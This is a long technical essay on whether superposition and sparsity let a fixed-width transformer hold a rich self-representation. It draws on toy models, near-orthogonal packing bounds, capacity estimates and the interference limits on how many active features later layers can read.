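# Whether sparsity and superposition allow rich self-representation in a fixed-width network

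## The bandwidth argument and the reply from superposition

A neural network has a self-representation when some part of its internal state carries information about the network's own state or dispositions, and other parts of the network can use that information as such. For example, a language model would have a small self-representation if it held a signal meaning "this answer is probably wrong" and its later layers acted on that signal. The bandwidth argument is that any self-model must be thin, because the network's working state is a list of numbers of fixed length, and a description of that state has to share the list with information about the task. The main reason to doubt this is superposition, which lets a network represent more properties than its state has numbers.

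### Width, features and interference

The networks discussed here are mostly transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. Each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back, where it stays until another layer subtracts it. The width, d, is the number of coordinates in the vector. It ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The examples from here on use d = 4,096, an ordinary width.

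A feature is a property that the network represents, such as that the text is in French or that it mentions a dog. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) were not confident in any single definition of the word, so they offered three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. To count features, it is enough to assume that each has its own direction in the space of possible vectors, and that the state at any moment is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is active. This assumption is somewhat simplified, since Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, cite evidence from language models of quantities that vary along curves and concepts that spread over several dimensions.

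A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the state and the feature's direction. If all the directions are orthogonal, each dot product gives only the strength of its own feature. But a d-dimensional space has room for only d orthogonal directions, so if there are more than d features, some of their directions must overlap.

The smallest useful example has three features in a plane. Direction 1 is (1, 0), direction 2 is (−0.5, 0.87) and direction 3 is (−0.5, −0.87), so they are 120 degrees apart. Each active feature has strength 1. The last column shows the values after a ReLU, a standard component of neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero.

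| Active features | State | Readings for 1, 2, 3 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Two coordinates can represent three features, and the readout is perfect when only one feature is active. When two are active, the right features are read out at half their strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel, and as Shi and colleagues point out, no decoder could distinguish this state from one in which no feature is active.

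Interference is the error that other active features add to a reading, and it accounts for every wrong number in the table. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. It works to the extent that the features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. If each of the three features is independently active 1 percent of the time, two or more are active together only about 3 times in 10,000.

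In the plane, any two of the three directions have an overlap of size one half, and no arrangement of three directions does better. The Welch bound, a lower limit on the largest overlap between any two directions in a set, is one half for this case but only about 1/64 for a million directions in 4,096 dimensions. This is why discussions of superposition speak of "almost orthogonal" directions, and why width helps more than the number of coordinates suggests.

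### The argument from width

The argument that a network is too narrow to represent itself has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A network must hold any model of itself in its own state.
2. That state has d coordinates.
3. Those coordinates are already in use.
4. Therefore the self-model must leave most of the state out.

The architecture supports premise 3. According to Elhage and colleagues, a single MLP layer (the part of a transformer layer that consists of simple nonlinear units, or neurons) typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons upstream outnumber the dimensions by 100 to one, and all of them communicate through the same residual stream. Elhage and colleagues expected "very high demand" for this space, and they saw hints of neurons that clear it. They also found that the vectors for input and output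 tokens mostly occupy a small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the rest for other layers. So premise 3 is plausible, but dimensions can be "in use" to varying degrees.

Premise 1 is less restrictive than it looks. Attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between token positions, lets the network draw on the vectors at earlier positions as well as the current one. This gives the network more room to store a short self-description. It helps little with a full one, because the state to be described also grows with every position.

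Quines, programs that print their own source code, show that self-description involves no paradox, but they don't show that a network has room to describe itself. A quine holds a description of its code and uses it twice, once as instructions and once as material to copy. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a quine-like system's description must include the decoder that turns the description back into a working program, which sets a minimum on how much self-information the system needs. In a network, the nearest thing to source code is the weights, the fixed numbers that training produces. At d = 4,096, one MLP layer of the usual proportions has two matrices of 4,096 by 16,384, or about 134 million weights. A state of 4,096 coordinates could not hold even that one layer unless the weights had a far shorter description. A quine also reproduces a fixed text, whereas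 the bandwidth argument concerns a state that changes with every token.

The economist Friedrich Hayek made a version of this argument in *The Sensory Order* (1952). He argued that an apparatus that classifies things must be more complex than the things it classifies, so a human brain can never fully explain its own operations. In his proof, an object may or may not fall under each of n headings. It can then differ from any other object in at most n ways, but the apparatus must respond differently to each of the 2^n possible combinations of headings. With ten headings, there are about a thousand combinations.

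This comparison is flawed because Hayek measures the object by its attributes but the apparatus by its possible responses. Ten on-off switches give 1,024 distinct responses, so an apparatus needs no more switches than the object has attributes. The argument still supports a weaker claim, that a full description needs as much capacity as the thing it describes, and that something that must also do other work does not have that much to spare.

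### The reply from superposition

The bandwidth argument can lead to a similar mistake about units. Inferring that there is little room because the coordinates are in use assumes that each coordinate holds only one item. Elhage and colleagues reject this assumption in the toy-model paper. A representation made of directions can store more features than it has dimensions, and they trained small networks that did so once the features were sparse enough.

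Suppose the network of width 4,096 has a vocabulary (written m) of one million features, where "vocabulary" means every feature a layer can represent, active or not. That is about 244 features per coordinate, and there may still be room for more. A feature about the network itself is a direction like any other, and adding a thousand such features would enlarge the vocabulary by 0.1%.

So premises 1 to 3 can all be true without the conclusion following from them. But a count of directions shows little by itself. Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities that researchers have called capacity, and the ratio of features to dimensions is the least informative, since it alone guarantees neither that anyone can read the features nor how much information they carry. Their stricter definition of superposition requires both overlapping directions and a single decoder that recovers every feature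 in the set to a stated accuracy. The three directions in the plane meet this definition when the features are sparse enough, but not when all three are usually on.

Superposition can also be used to argue against self-representation. It makes room for a self-model by letting features overlap, but the overlap would also make the self-model less accurate. A part of the network that monitors overlapping features gets contaminated readings, and a further part that monitors the monitor gets worse ones. This worry is sound in principle, but its force depends on how many features are active together, a factor missing from both the bandwidth argument and the simple reply.

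### Three demands on a self-model

The force of the bandwidth argument also depends on what the self-model must contain. Leaving out most of the state is a serious problem only if a self-representation has to be a replica, rather than just informative. People who use the argument tend to switch between three demands: a complete copy of the current state, a list of the currently active features, and a few summary facts.

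Superposition cannot supply a complete copy and leave room for anything else. A vector in a real network can hold only a finite amount of information because the network has limited precision and noise. According to Shi and colleagues, if each of a vector's d coordinates can take L distinguishable values, the whole vector can take at most L^d. With L = 256 and d = 4,096, its capacity is 32,768 bits.

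A network with N distinguishable states must use them to carry both working content, with A possible values, and a self-description, with B possible values. If the two can vary independently, A times B cannot exceed N. A self-description that distinguishes all N states needs B = N, which forces A = 1, so the working content could carry no information about the text. Superposition changes the directions in which a network encodes information, but it does not change N.

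A network could get around the counting argument by using half of its capacity for its work and the other half for a duplicate of that work. Because the two halves would always match, the duplicate would identify the network's whole state, including the duplicate itself. But half the capacity would then hold no new information, and any further content would need its own duplicate too.

More general results point the same way. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer, whether classical or quantum, deterministic or random. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024), in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, found a related limit on internal monitors. In their model, a measuring device is built from more degrees of freedom than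 it can read, so it cannot take in enough bits even to count its own parts. Adding another monitor on top repeats the problem.

These theorems hold for any finite system, at any width, so they don't support the complaint that a particular network is too *narrow*. Fields and colleagues also call self-knowledge "fundamentally confabulatory". If they mean that self-knowledge is never accurate, this seems to me too strong a reading of their result. A component may correctly register one fact about another component without being able to work out everything it does, just as a fuel gauge can show the fuel level without containing a model of the engine.

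**An inventory of active features** could be far shorter than a full record of the state if only a few hundred features out of a million are active. But the inventory has to be more than the features themselves. When a feature for French text is active, the state carries information about the text. To also represent *that this feature is active*, the state needs a second-order feature, which represents that another feature is active or how strongly.

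*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction for verbal self-reports. For a model's description of its own state to count as introspection, it must be accurate and depend causally on that state through an internal route, not through text the model has already produced. The remaining criterion, which matters most for an inventory, is that the model must have registered the fact about itself internally rather than translating the state directly into words. An impulse to say "love" that directly produces the word "love" would not meet this criterion.

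Giving every feature in the example a second-order partner would double the vocabulary from one million to two million. The partners would have no partners of their own, since otherwise the list would never end. If every active feature also activated its partner, the number of features active at once would double too. Superposition can easily accommodate the larger vocabulary, but whether it can accommodate twice as many active features depends on how many were already active.

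The network might represent a few summary facts about itself, such as how confident it is, what role it is playing, whether someone is testing it, and whether it has just made an error. Even with a dedicated coordinate for each, these four would take up about a tenth of one percent of the width, so limited width is no objection to them, even without superposition. Hayek's position allows for something similar, since he held that a brain can understand the general principle on which it works but not the detail.

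Summary facts raise other doubts. The network has to compute them from its internal activity, and a correct statement may have a simpler source. A model can accurately describe itself as a transformer because it learned the sentence in training, without inspecting its own workings. Some of these facts also hold for a whole conversation, so the features that carry them may be active nearly all the time, which makes them a poor fit for superposition because it relies on sparsity.

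### The quantity still to be found

The example now has a width of d = 4,096 and a vocabulary of m = one million. (Shi and colleagues use d for the vocabulary and m for the width.) It does not yet specify the active load, k, which is the number of features active at the same moment.

The number of features active at once, k, can be large even when each feature is rare. If each of the million features is active on one token in 10,000, k averages 100. If each is active on one token in 1,000, k averages 1,000, and reading any one active feature involves interference from about 999 others. The feature vocabulary and the network's width could be the same in both cases.

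The argument depends first on how many distinct self-descriptions fit into 4,096 coordinates, because if that number is small, the other questions don't matter. The next questions are how large k can be while the features remain readable, and how much computation a self-description takes, since a layer with room to store a feature may be unable to compute it. States that are always active need separate treatment because they add to k on every token. The resulting limits can then be compared with experiments on language models.

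## How many distinct self-descriptions fit

In a network that represents properties as directions, a self-description is a set of active features about the network. The number of different self-descriptions a layer can represent therefore depends on how many feature directions fit into its 4,096 coordinates. The toy models of 2022 show how training arranges these directions, and a geometric result from 1984 explains why there can be so many.

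### A network small enough to inspect

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so Elhage and colleagues tested their toy model on artificial data whose features they knew. Each input x is a list of numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1, so at S = 0.9 a feature is active one time in ten. Features also differ in importance, which determines how heavily errors in them count.

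The network has to pass x through a bottleneck with fewer coordinates than there are features, and then reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The matrix W has one column per feature, and that column is the feature's direction. The short vector h is therefore the sum of the active features' directions, and multiplying it by the transpose Wᵀ gives one reading per feature. The network then adds a constant b to each reading and applies the ReLU. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss, which is the squared error weighted by importance:

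L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Features in this setup can share coordinates but do not have to. Training can leave a feature unrepresented by shrinking its column to zero, give it a direction perpendicular to all the others, or let it overlap with them.

With five features and two coordinates, the number of features the network represented depended on sparsity. When every feature was always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and left out the other three. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, the network represented the four most important ones as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and left out only the fifth. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger versions, with 20 features in five coordinates and 80 in 20, behaved similarly. At every level of sparsity, a control network without the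 ReLU represented only the most important features, one per coordinate.

The ReLU lets two features share one coordinate by pointing in opposite directions. Suppose feature A has direction +1 and feature B has direction −1. If A is active at 0.8 and B is off, then h = 0.8 and the readings are 0.8 for A and −0.8 for B. The ReLU turns the −0.8 into zero, so both outputs are correct. If B is also active, at 0.5, then h = 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0, which are both wrong. Sharing therefore causes errors only when both features are active, which is 1% of inputs if each is independently active 10% of the time. Ignoring B would cause errors whenever B is active, which is 10% of inputs. Without the ReLU, the false reading of −0.8 would remain, and sharing would be no better than ignoring B.

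Some interference is positive. In the pentagon, each direction has a small positive overlap with its two neighbours, and the ReLU lets positive readings through. In the trained networks, the bias b is slightly negative, which pushes small false readings below zero.

### What the arrangements looked like

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 30 coordinates to represent 400 equally important features. They defined a feature's dimensionality as the fraction of a coordinate it has to itself. To calculate it, they divided the squared length of the feature's direction by the sum of the squared overlaps between that direction and every feature's direction, including its own. For each feature in an opposite pair, the result is 1/(1 + 1), or one half. The values clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a regular shape, instead of spreading smoothly as they had expected.

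| Shape | Features | Coordinates | Dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The densest of these shapes holds fewer than three features per coordinate, while the running example, with a million features in 4,096 coordinates, needs 244. These experiments show that trained networks can use superposition, but they are not evidence for a ratio that high. Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry might be partly a quirk of the toy model, and said it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

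Their experiments with unequal features are more relevant to self-description. They started with five features arranged in a pentagon, each active 5% of the time, and changed how often one of them was active. When that feature became more frequent, the other four directions moved away from it, and when it became rarer, they moved closer. Below a certain frequency, the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of opposite directions, and the network stopped representing the rare feature.

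A network's features about itself would differ in frequency in the same way. "I am answering a user" would be active throughout most conversations, and "I have just contradicted myself" only occasionally. If the toy result carries over, the common feature takes more than an equal share of the space, while the rare one may get none unless it is important enough to the task. Training won't necessarily fill spare room with self-descriptions, because a feature has to reduce the loss by more than its interference raises it.

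### What later theory added

The 2022 results came mostly from training runs and formulas for very small cases. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) kept the same network but simplified the task to prove general results. Their features are either on or off, and the network succeeds if its non-zero outputs are exactly the features that were on. They proved that the network succeeds for suitable sets of directions, including random ones, as long as few enough features are on. The constants b in their proofs are negative and roughly equal, as earlier researchers had seen in trained toy models.

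Ivanitskiy and colleagues also distinguish features from the possible patterns of active features, which are far more numerous. They cite evidence from real models, including a 2025 finding that weight matrices in the language model GPT-2 partly resemble the evenly spread arrangements favoured under the theory. This makes it less likely that superposition occurs only in toy models, although it doesn't show how many features GPT-2 has.

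### Counting nearly perpendicular directions

Let ε be the largest overlap, positive or negative, that a layer of width d tolerates between two directions, where overlap is the cosine of the angle between them. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, published in 1984, implies that the number of available directions grows exponentially with dε². A short argument using random directions gives a usable estimate of that number.

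1. Draw two directions at random in d dimensions. The chance that their overlap exceeds ε is at most 2·exp(−dε²/2).
2. N directions form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. The chance that at least one pair exceeds ε is therefore at most N(N − 1)·exp(−dε²/2).
3. If N is no larger than exp(dε²/4), this chance is less than 1. So at least one set of N directions must exist in which no pair exceeds ε.

At d = 4,096, the guarantee comes to the following.

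| Largest overlap allowed (ε) | Directions guaranteed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 13 |
| 0.1 | about 28,000 |
| 0.116 | about 1 million |
| 0.119 | about 2 million |
| 0.2 | about 6 × 10¹⁷ |

The running example's vocabulary of one million therefore fits if any two directions may overlap by up to about 0.116. Most pairs would overlap far less, since the typical overlap between random directions at this width is 1/64, or about 0.016.

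Giving every feature a second-order partner that labels it doubles the vocabulary to two million but raises the guaranteed worst overlap only from 0.116 to 0.119. Width has a much larger effect, since doubling d at a fixed ε squares the guaranteed number of directions, from 28,000 to almost 800 million at ε = 0.1.

The constant in the exponent also matters. *The Physics of Representations*, a chapter of Princeton lecture notes on deep learning, gives the count as roughly exp(dε²). This correctly describes how the count grows, but using it to calculate the count at ε = 0.1 gives 6 × 10¹⁷ directions instead of 28,000.

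The figures in the table are lower bounds on how many directions fit. In the first row, where ε = 0.05, the bound is only about 13, but at least 4,096 directions fit because the 4,096 coordinate axes are all perpendicular. The bound is this low because random drawing is a poor way to arrange a modest number of directions. The Welch bound implies that the worst overlap among a million directions is at least about 0.016, so the best achievable value is between 0.016 and 0.116.

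### Estimates for real models

In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) tried to estimate how many directions are available in dozens of open language models. This required a value of ε for each model and a formula for how many directions fit at that value.

To estimate ε, Guha used token embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to tokens before any layer processes them. Some pairs of embeddings overlap because the tokens are related, such as "cat" and "cats". Guha assumed that the remaining overlaps measure how much accidental similarity the model can function with, and set ε at the average overlap plus two standard deviations.

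To find the formula, Guha started with up to 32,000 random directions in up to 4,096 dimensions and adjusted them to shrink the largest overlaps. The adjusted sets packed much more tightly than random ones. The formula d·exp(dε²/C), with C about 1.3, fit the number of directions much better than the Johnson-Lindenstrauss formula did. The estimates for individual models come from a more flexible version with four fitted constants. Six of those models have a width of 4,096, the largest number of dimensions tested.

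| Model | Estimated ε | Estimated capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 0.070 | 133 million |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.065 | 40 million |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.060 | 15 million |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.059 | 14 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.055 | 6 million |
| Qwen 3 235B A22B | 0.049 | 2 million |

All six estimates exceed the million features of the running example. Tokens also take up directions, but in Llama 2 7B they account for only about 64,000 of the 40 million directions. The method fails for another group of models, most of them narrower, whose embeddings overlap so much that ε exceeds 0.2. Guha gives no capacity estimates for these models, nearly all of which use one matrix for both input and output tokens.

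The estimates may not apply to self-descriptions, because they use token embeddings, which are fixed vectors at the input to the network, while a self-description would be somewhere in the middle layers. Guha treats the extension to those layers as a hypothesis and suggests testing it by measuring overlaps inside the network. The estimates are also very sensitive to ε. From Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, ε falls by only 0.004 but the estimated capacity falls by more than half.

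The definition of ε raises a more basic problem. In the packing formula, ε limits the largest overlap in a set, but Guha uses the average overlap plus two standard deviations, which describes the typical spread. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.031 on Guha's measure whether there were a thousand of them or a billion, so a low score doesn't show how many directions the model has room for. The same mismatch undermines Guha's claim that the standard guarantee is far too low for Llama 2 7B because it guarantees only about eight directions and the model has 32,000 tokens. Many pairs of those tokens overlap by more than the ε in the calculation, so the tokens don't meet the guarantee's condition.

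The formula also extrapolates well beyond its data, which stop at 32,000 directions. For Llama 2 7B, the simple version gives about 2 billion directions and the flexible version gives 40 million, although both fit the data closely. Guha recommends using the capacities to compare models, not as absolute numbers, and even the comparison depends on how ε is measured. The packing experiment is more reliable because it controlled the largest overlap, and it confirms that deliberate arrangements do better than random ones. But the case for a large vocabulary doesn't need these estimates, because the random guarantee already provides a million directions.

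### Features about the model itself

A network may have room for many self-descriptions without having learned them. Researchers usually look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises active dictionary entries, so almost all entries are inactive on any given token.

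Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. Their dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. The researchers chose these sizes, so the numbers don't measure how many concepts the model can represent. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the entries never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. Almost 12 million did, and they covered subjects ranging from the Golden Gate Bridge to errors in code.

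Some of the entries concern the model's own role. Templeton and colleagues found several that were active across many prompts in the chat format, in which a human and an assistant take turns, although the text used to train the dictionaries contained no such prompts. One of these entries responds to dialogue and to the idea of an assistant. When asked who it was, the unmodified model answered that it was an artificial intelligence made by Anthropic. When the researchers set this entry to negative two times its normal maximum, the model answered that it was a person who was there to help.

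The researchers also put four personal questions to the model, such as how it felt and what was going on in its head. They discarded any feature that was also active when the question was about the weather. The features that remained included:

- robots and other artificial beings
- an AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity
- ghosts and souls
- being trapped or confined
- machines that lack consciousness or emotions
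- service workers doing their jobs
- people who give a cheerful but insincere answer when asked how they are
- fictional characters who realise that they are fictional

A feature gets its label from the texts that activate it, and those texts are mostly not about the model, so the features in this list do not necessarily describe the model itself. When a feature labelled "AI assistant" is active, it may indicate only that the text is about AI assistants, or that the next lines belong to a character who is an AI assistant. Or it may carry information about what is happening inside the network at that moment.

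The suppression test favours the reading about a character, because changing the feature changed the character the model played. It doesn't support the reading about internal activity, because the network can tell from the chat format that an assistant is about to speak, without monitoring itself. The test also doesn't show that the feature carries information *about* the network's role. The feature might simply set the role, as a thermostat dial sets a temperature without measuring it. Templeton and colleagues urge similar caution, noting that a model might use features for emotions when it tells someone that it has no emotions.

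Another of their examples comes closer to a present state. They asked the model to forget a word, which its architecture doesn't allow, and it replied that it had. Just before it answered, a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When they forced that feature to twice its normal maximum, the model gave the word and replied that it could not forget it. The feature was active when the network arguably did face a conflict, and strengthening it made the answer more accurate. However, the texts that activate it most strongly are about people in difficult situations, and any reader could recognise a request to forget something as an awkward situation. Deciding between these explanations would require changing the network's internal state while keeping the text fixed, then checking whether the feature changed too.

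Claude 3 Sonnet has features that it could use in a self-description, and at least one of them affects how the model describes itself. The dictionary study doesn't establish that any of them tracks the network's own activity.

### Vocabulary is not message length

The large figures in this section measure the size of the vocabulary, which is different from how much the network can represent at once. In the 34-million-entry dictionary, for example, fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token, or less than one in 100,000.

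Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the difference with three colours in a plane. Red, green and blue get the three directions at 120 degrees from the previous section, and each colour can have any strength from 0 to 1. A dark red with only red at one third strength produces exactly the same vector as a salmon pink with full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue. If no more than two colours can be active at once, that vector can only mean the dark red. The vocabulary includes all three colours, but the plane can't give every mixture of them its own vector.

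The same limit applies to the running example. If a million features could be on or off in any combination, a layer would need 2^1,000,000 distinct states, but its capacity of 32,768 bits allows only 2^32,768.

The number of distinct self-descriptions can still be very large. If a thousand of the million features are about the network and up to three of them are active at a time, there are about 167 million possible self-descriptions. Picking one of them takes about 27 bits, and each contains at most three statements, such as "I am playing the assistant", "I am unsure of this answer" and "someone may be testing me". A larger vocabulary gives the network more statements to choose from, but the active load still limits how many it can make at once.

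## How many can be active and still be read

Interference grows with the number of active features, k, until it overwhelms the signal. The limit on k depends on how later layers read the features, whether this must work for every possible combination of active features or only for typical ones, and how many readings must be correct.

### The error in one reading

Take k active features, each with strength 1 and a random direction of length 1. If feature A is inactive, its reading should be 0, but the dot product of the state and A's direction gives the sum of the overlaps between A's direction and the k active ones. At width d, each overlap has a typical size of 1/√d and is as likely to be negative as positive. The errors therefore partly cancel, and k of them together come to about √k times one of them:

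typical interference ≈ √k × 1/√d = √(k/d)

At d = 4,096, this error is 0.16 for 100 active features and 0.49 for 1,000. If A is active, its reading is 1 plus an error of about the same size. When features differ in strength, the sum of their squared strengths replaces k, so a feature at half strength counts as a quarter of a feature.

A linear readout uses the dot product as its estimate of the feature's strength, so the error stays in the estimate. A threshold readout decides only whether the feature is on, by comparing the dot product with a cutoff, so an error has no effect unless it pushes the dot product across the cutoff. With 100 active features and a cutoff of 0.5, an inactive feature looks active only if its error is more than 3.2 times the typical size, which happens about 7 times in 10,000.

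That detector works well for one feature. But if the network applies it to a million features, about 690 inactive ones will look active alongside the 100 that are. Identifying every feature correctly requires a lower load or a better cutoff.

### Reading every possible state

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that a layer's state is a weighted sum of feature directions, while linear accessibility means that a later layer can recover each feature's weight in that sum with a single dot product. They ask how wide a layer must be for both to hold in every state with at most k active features.

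Without the second requirement, the answer comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. A width of k·log(m/k), up to a constant factor, is enough. Among all the lists of feature strengths that would produce the observed state, the decoder finds the one with the smallest total strength. This requires solving for a million unknowns, which takes far more computation than one dot product per feature.

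With linear readout, the required width grows roughly with the square of the number of active features. Garg and colleagues prove that, for k active features out of m, a width of order k²·log m is enough and a width of order (k²/log k)·log(m/k) is necessary. Doubling the number of active features therefore requires nearly four times the width.

A short proof shows that k²·log m is enough. If no two directions overlap by more than μ, then k active features can shift a reading by at most kμ. With a cutoff of 0.5, every decision is correct if kμ is below 0.5. In the running example, random directions are guaranteed to overlap by at most about 0.116, so this argument covers only four active features. Even an ideal arrangement, with a worst overlap of 0.016, would raise that number to only about 32.

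The lower bound is harder to prove because a network can write a feature along one direction and read it along another. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (0.6, 0.8), which overlap by 0.6. A probe (the vector a later layer uses for reading) of (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". A probe of (0, 1.25) does the reverse. Garg and colleagues construct large sets of features that are still readable even though their directions are all nearly parallel. Their proof therefore looks at the overlaps between probes and directions, since showing that crowded directions must overlap isn't enough.

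1. Make a table with a row for each probe and a column for each feature, where each entry is the probe's response to that feature. Entries on the diagonal must be close to 1. Because all the vectors have d coordinates, the table has at most d independent rows.
2. By a theorem that Noga Alon published in 2003, a table with ones on the diagonal and very small entries elsewhere must have many independent rows. If d is below the bound, some entry off the diagonal must therefore exceed ε/k, where ε is the error the network can tolerate.
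3. That is only one bad pair, but the same reasoning applies to any group containing about one in 4k of the features. Every such group contains a bad pair. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of links, then implies that bad pairs are common enough for some probe to respond too strongly to at least 2k other features.
4. At least k of those features push the reading in the same direction. If exactly these k are active, the error exceeds k × ε/k = ε.

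Garg and colleagues prove that the same bound holds for features that are either on or off, even when each feature has its own cutoff. Adding a constant and a ReLU doesn't help, because neither can reverse the order of two dot products. If the output separates "on" from "off", a cutoff on the dot product would have done so too. Garg and colleagues leave open what a decoder with two or more layers could achieve.

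The proof depends on choosing the active features that cause the largest reading error. Among a million random directions, the eight closest to a given feature's direction each overlap with it by about 0.07. If those eight are active and the given feature is off, it still reads about 0.56, enough to cross a cutoff of 0.5. Eight features picked at random would produce an error of about 0.04. A worst-case bound matters if the network encounters such combinations, or if someone can choose inputs to create them.

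### Reading typical states

Ivanitskiy and colleagues found the same gap between worst and typical cases. In their model, a ReLU readout of random directions works for almost all states up to a load of order d/log m, but for every state only up to a load of order √(d/log m). These results show how the maximum load grows with width but don't give a number for a particular network.

The best source for a number is *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which derives the exact distribution of readings when the directions are random and the active features are chosen independently of them. Apart from small corrections, the readings of inactive features follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of √(k/d), and those of active features follow one of the same width around 1. When Li and colleagues simulated 8 active features out of 40 in 60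 dimensions, they found no detectable difference from this distribution.

The load limit follows from the extremes of the two curves.

1. Among n independent draws from a bell curve, the largest lies about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the centre.
2. The highest reading of an inactive feature is therefore about √(2 ln m) × √(k/d).
3. The lowest reading of an active feature is about 1 − √(2 ln k) × √(k/d).
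4. One cutoff can separate the two groups only if the highest inactive reading is below the lowest active one. This requires a width of at least

d = k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln m))²

This matches the threshold that Li and colleagues prove for recovering features, except that they use m − k in place of m, which makes no practical difference here. As k and m grow, the chance that every decision is right approaches 1 above this width and 0 below it.

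With a million features and 62 of them active, the two square roots are 2.87 and 5.26. Their sum squared is about 66, and 62 × 66 is about 4,096. The cutoff that separates the groups is about 0.65. Making the vocabulary a thousand times larger, at one billion features, lowers the limit only to about 48 active features, because the vocabulary enters through a logarithm, while the number of active features multiplies the whole expression.

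The formula overstates the extremes at realistic sizes. Replacing its two square roots with exact quantiles of the bell curve raises the limit from 62 to about 83. But Li and colleagues stress that such a threshold is the centre of a transition, not a safe operating point. The next table applies their read law to the example, using the best cutoff for each load.

| Active features | Expected wrong decisions among a million | Chance that all are right |
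|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 62 | 0.2 | about 80% |
| 83 | 2 | about 14% |
| 100 | 6 | less than 1% |

These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real model. They are based on random directions, equal strengths, and active sets that are independent of the directions. Training could violate all three assumptions, and Li and colleagues leave learned directions as an open problem. Their proof of the limit covers only probes that use a feature's own direction, so a probe adapted to the other directions might do somewhat better.

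A more elaborate decoder can do better. Li and colleagues cite a result for decoders that look for the combination of features with the smallest total strength that would produce the state. Without noise, this method recovers a typical state at a width of about 2k·ln(m/k), which allows about 250 active features at the example's width.

| Method | States covered | Active features at d = 4,096, m = 1 million |
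|---|---|---|
| Search for the smallest total strength | Typical, without noise | about 250 |
| One cutoff per feature | Typical | about 62 |
| One cutoff per feature, guaranteed by pairwise overlaps | All | 4 |

Under the cutoff formula, a network would need a width of about 26,000 to read Claude 3 Sonnet's 34-million-entry dictionary correctly with 300 entries active. The average token has fewer than 300 active. Large models can be that wide, so such a load is not absurd. The entries also vary in strength, and weak ones add less interference than the formula assumes.

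### Few errors and no errors

A network with 100 active features makes about six errors per million decisions about whether a feature is active, yet its full list of active features is almost never right. Anyone who claims that a network can read its own state therefore has to specify whether they mean judging individual features correctly or getting the full list right.

Li and colleagues show that if only average accuracy matters, the width only has to be much larger than k, however large the vocabulary is. When each output depends on a single feature, requiring almost no errors on average gives the same threshold as requiring a perfect result on almost every state. The two standards give different thresholds when each output depends on several features, for example when a layer checks every pair of features to see whether both are active. One unusually high reading then corrupts the result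 for every pair that includes that feature, so errors occur in bursts.

An average error can make a network look far worse or far better than it usually is. In one test on pairs, with 1,024 active features and an extremely large vocabulary, the network was right on all 4,096 simulated states, but its expected number of errors was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ because extremely rare states would produce enormous numbers of errors. In another test, the network made at least one error on 85% of states, although the expected share of wrong outputs was below 10⁻²¹.

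Most uses of a self-model do not require a perfect list of the active features. No single layer reads a million features, since an MLP layer in the example has 16,384 neurons and each neuron computes one weighted sum. If a later layer's computation depends on whether the model is unsure of its answer, it needs one correct reading, and it can get that even when so many features are active that the full list would contain errors.

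### What the active features convey

There are about 10²⁸⁶ ways to choose 62 active features from a million, so specifying one choice takes about 950 bits. The 4,096 coordinates, stored as sixteen-bit numbers, nominally hold 65,536 bits, so the choice of active features uses about 1.5% of that. If noise leaves only 256 distinguishable values per coordinate, the share rises to about 3%. Recording each feature's strength to eight bits, which is more precision than the interference allows, would add fewer than 500 bits.

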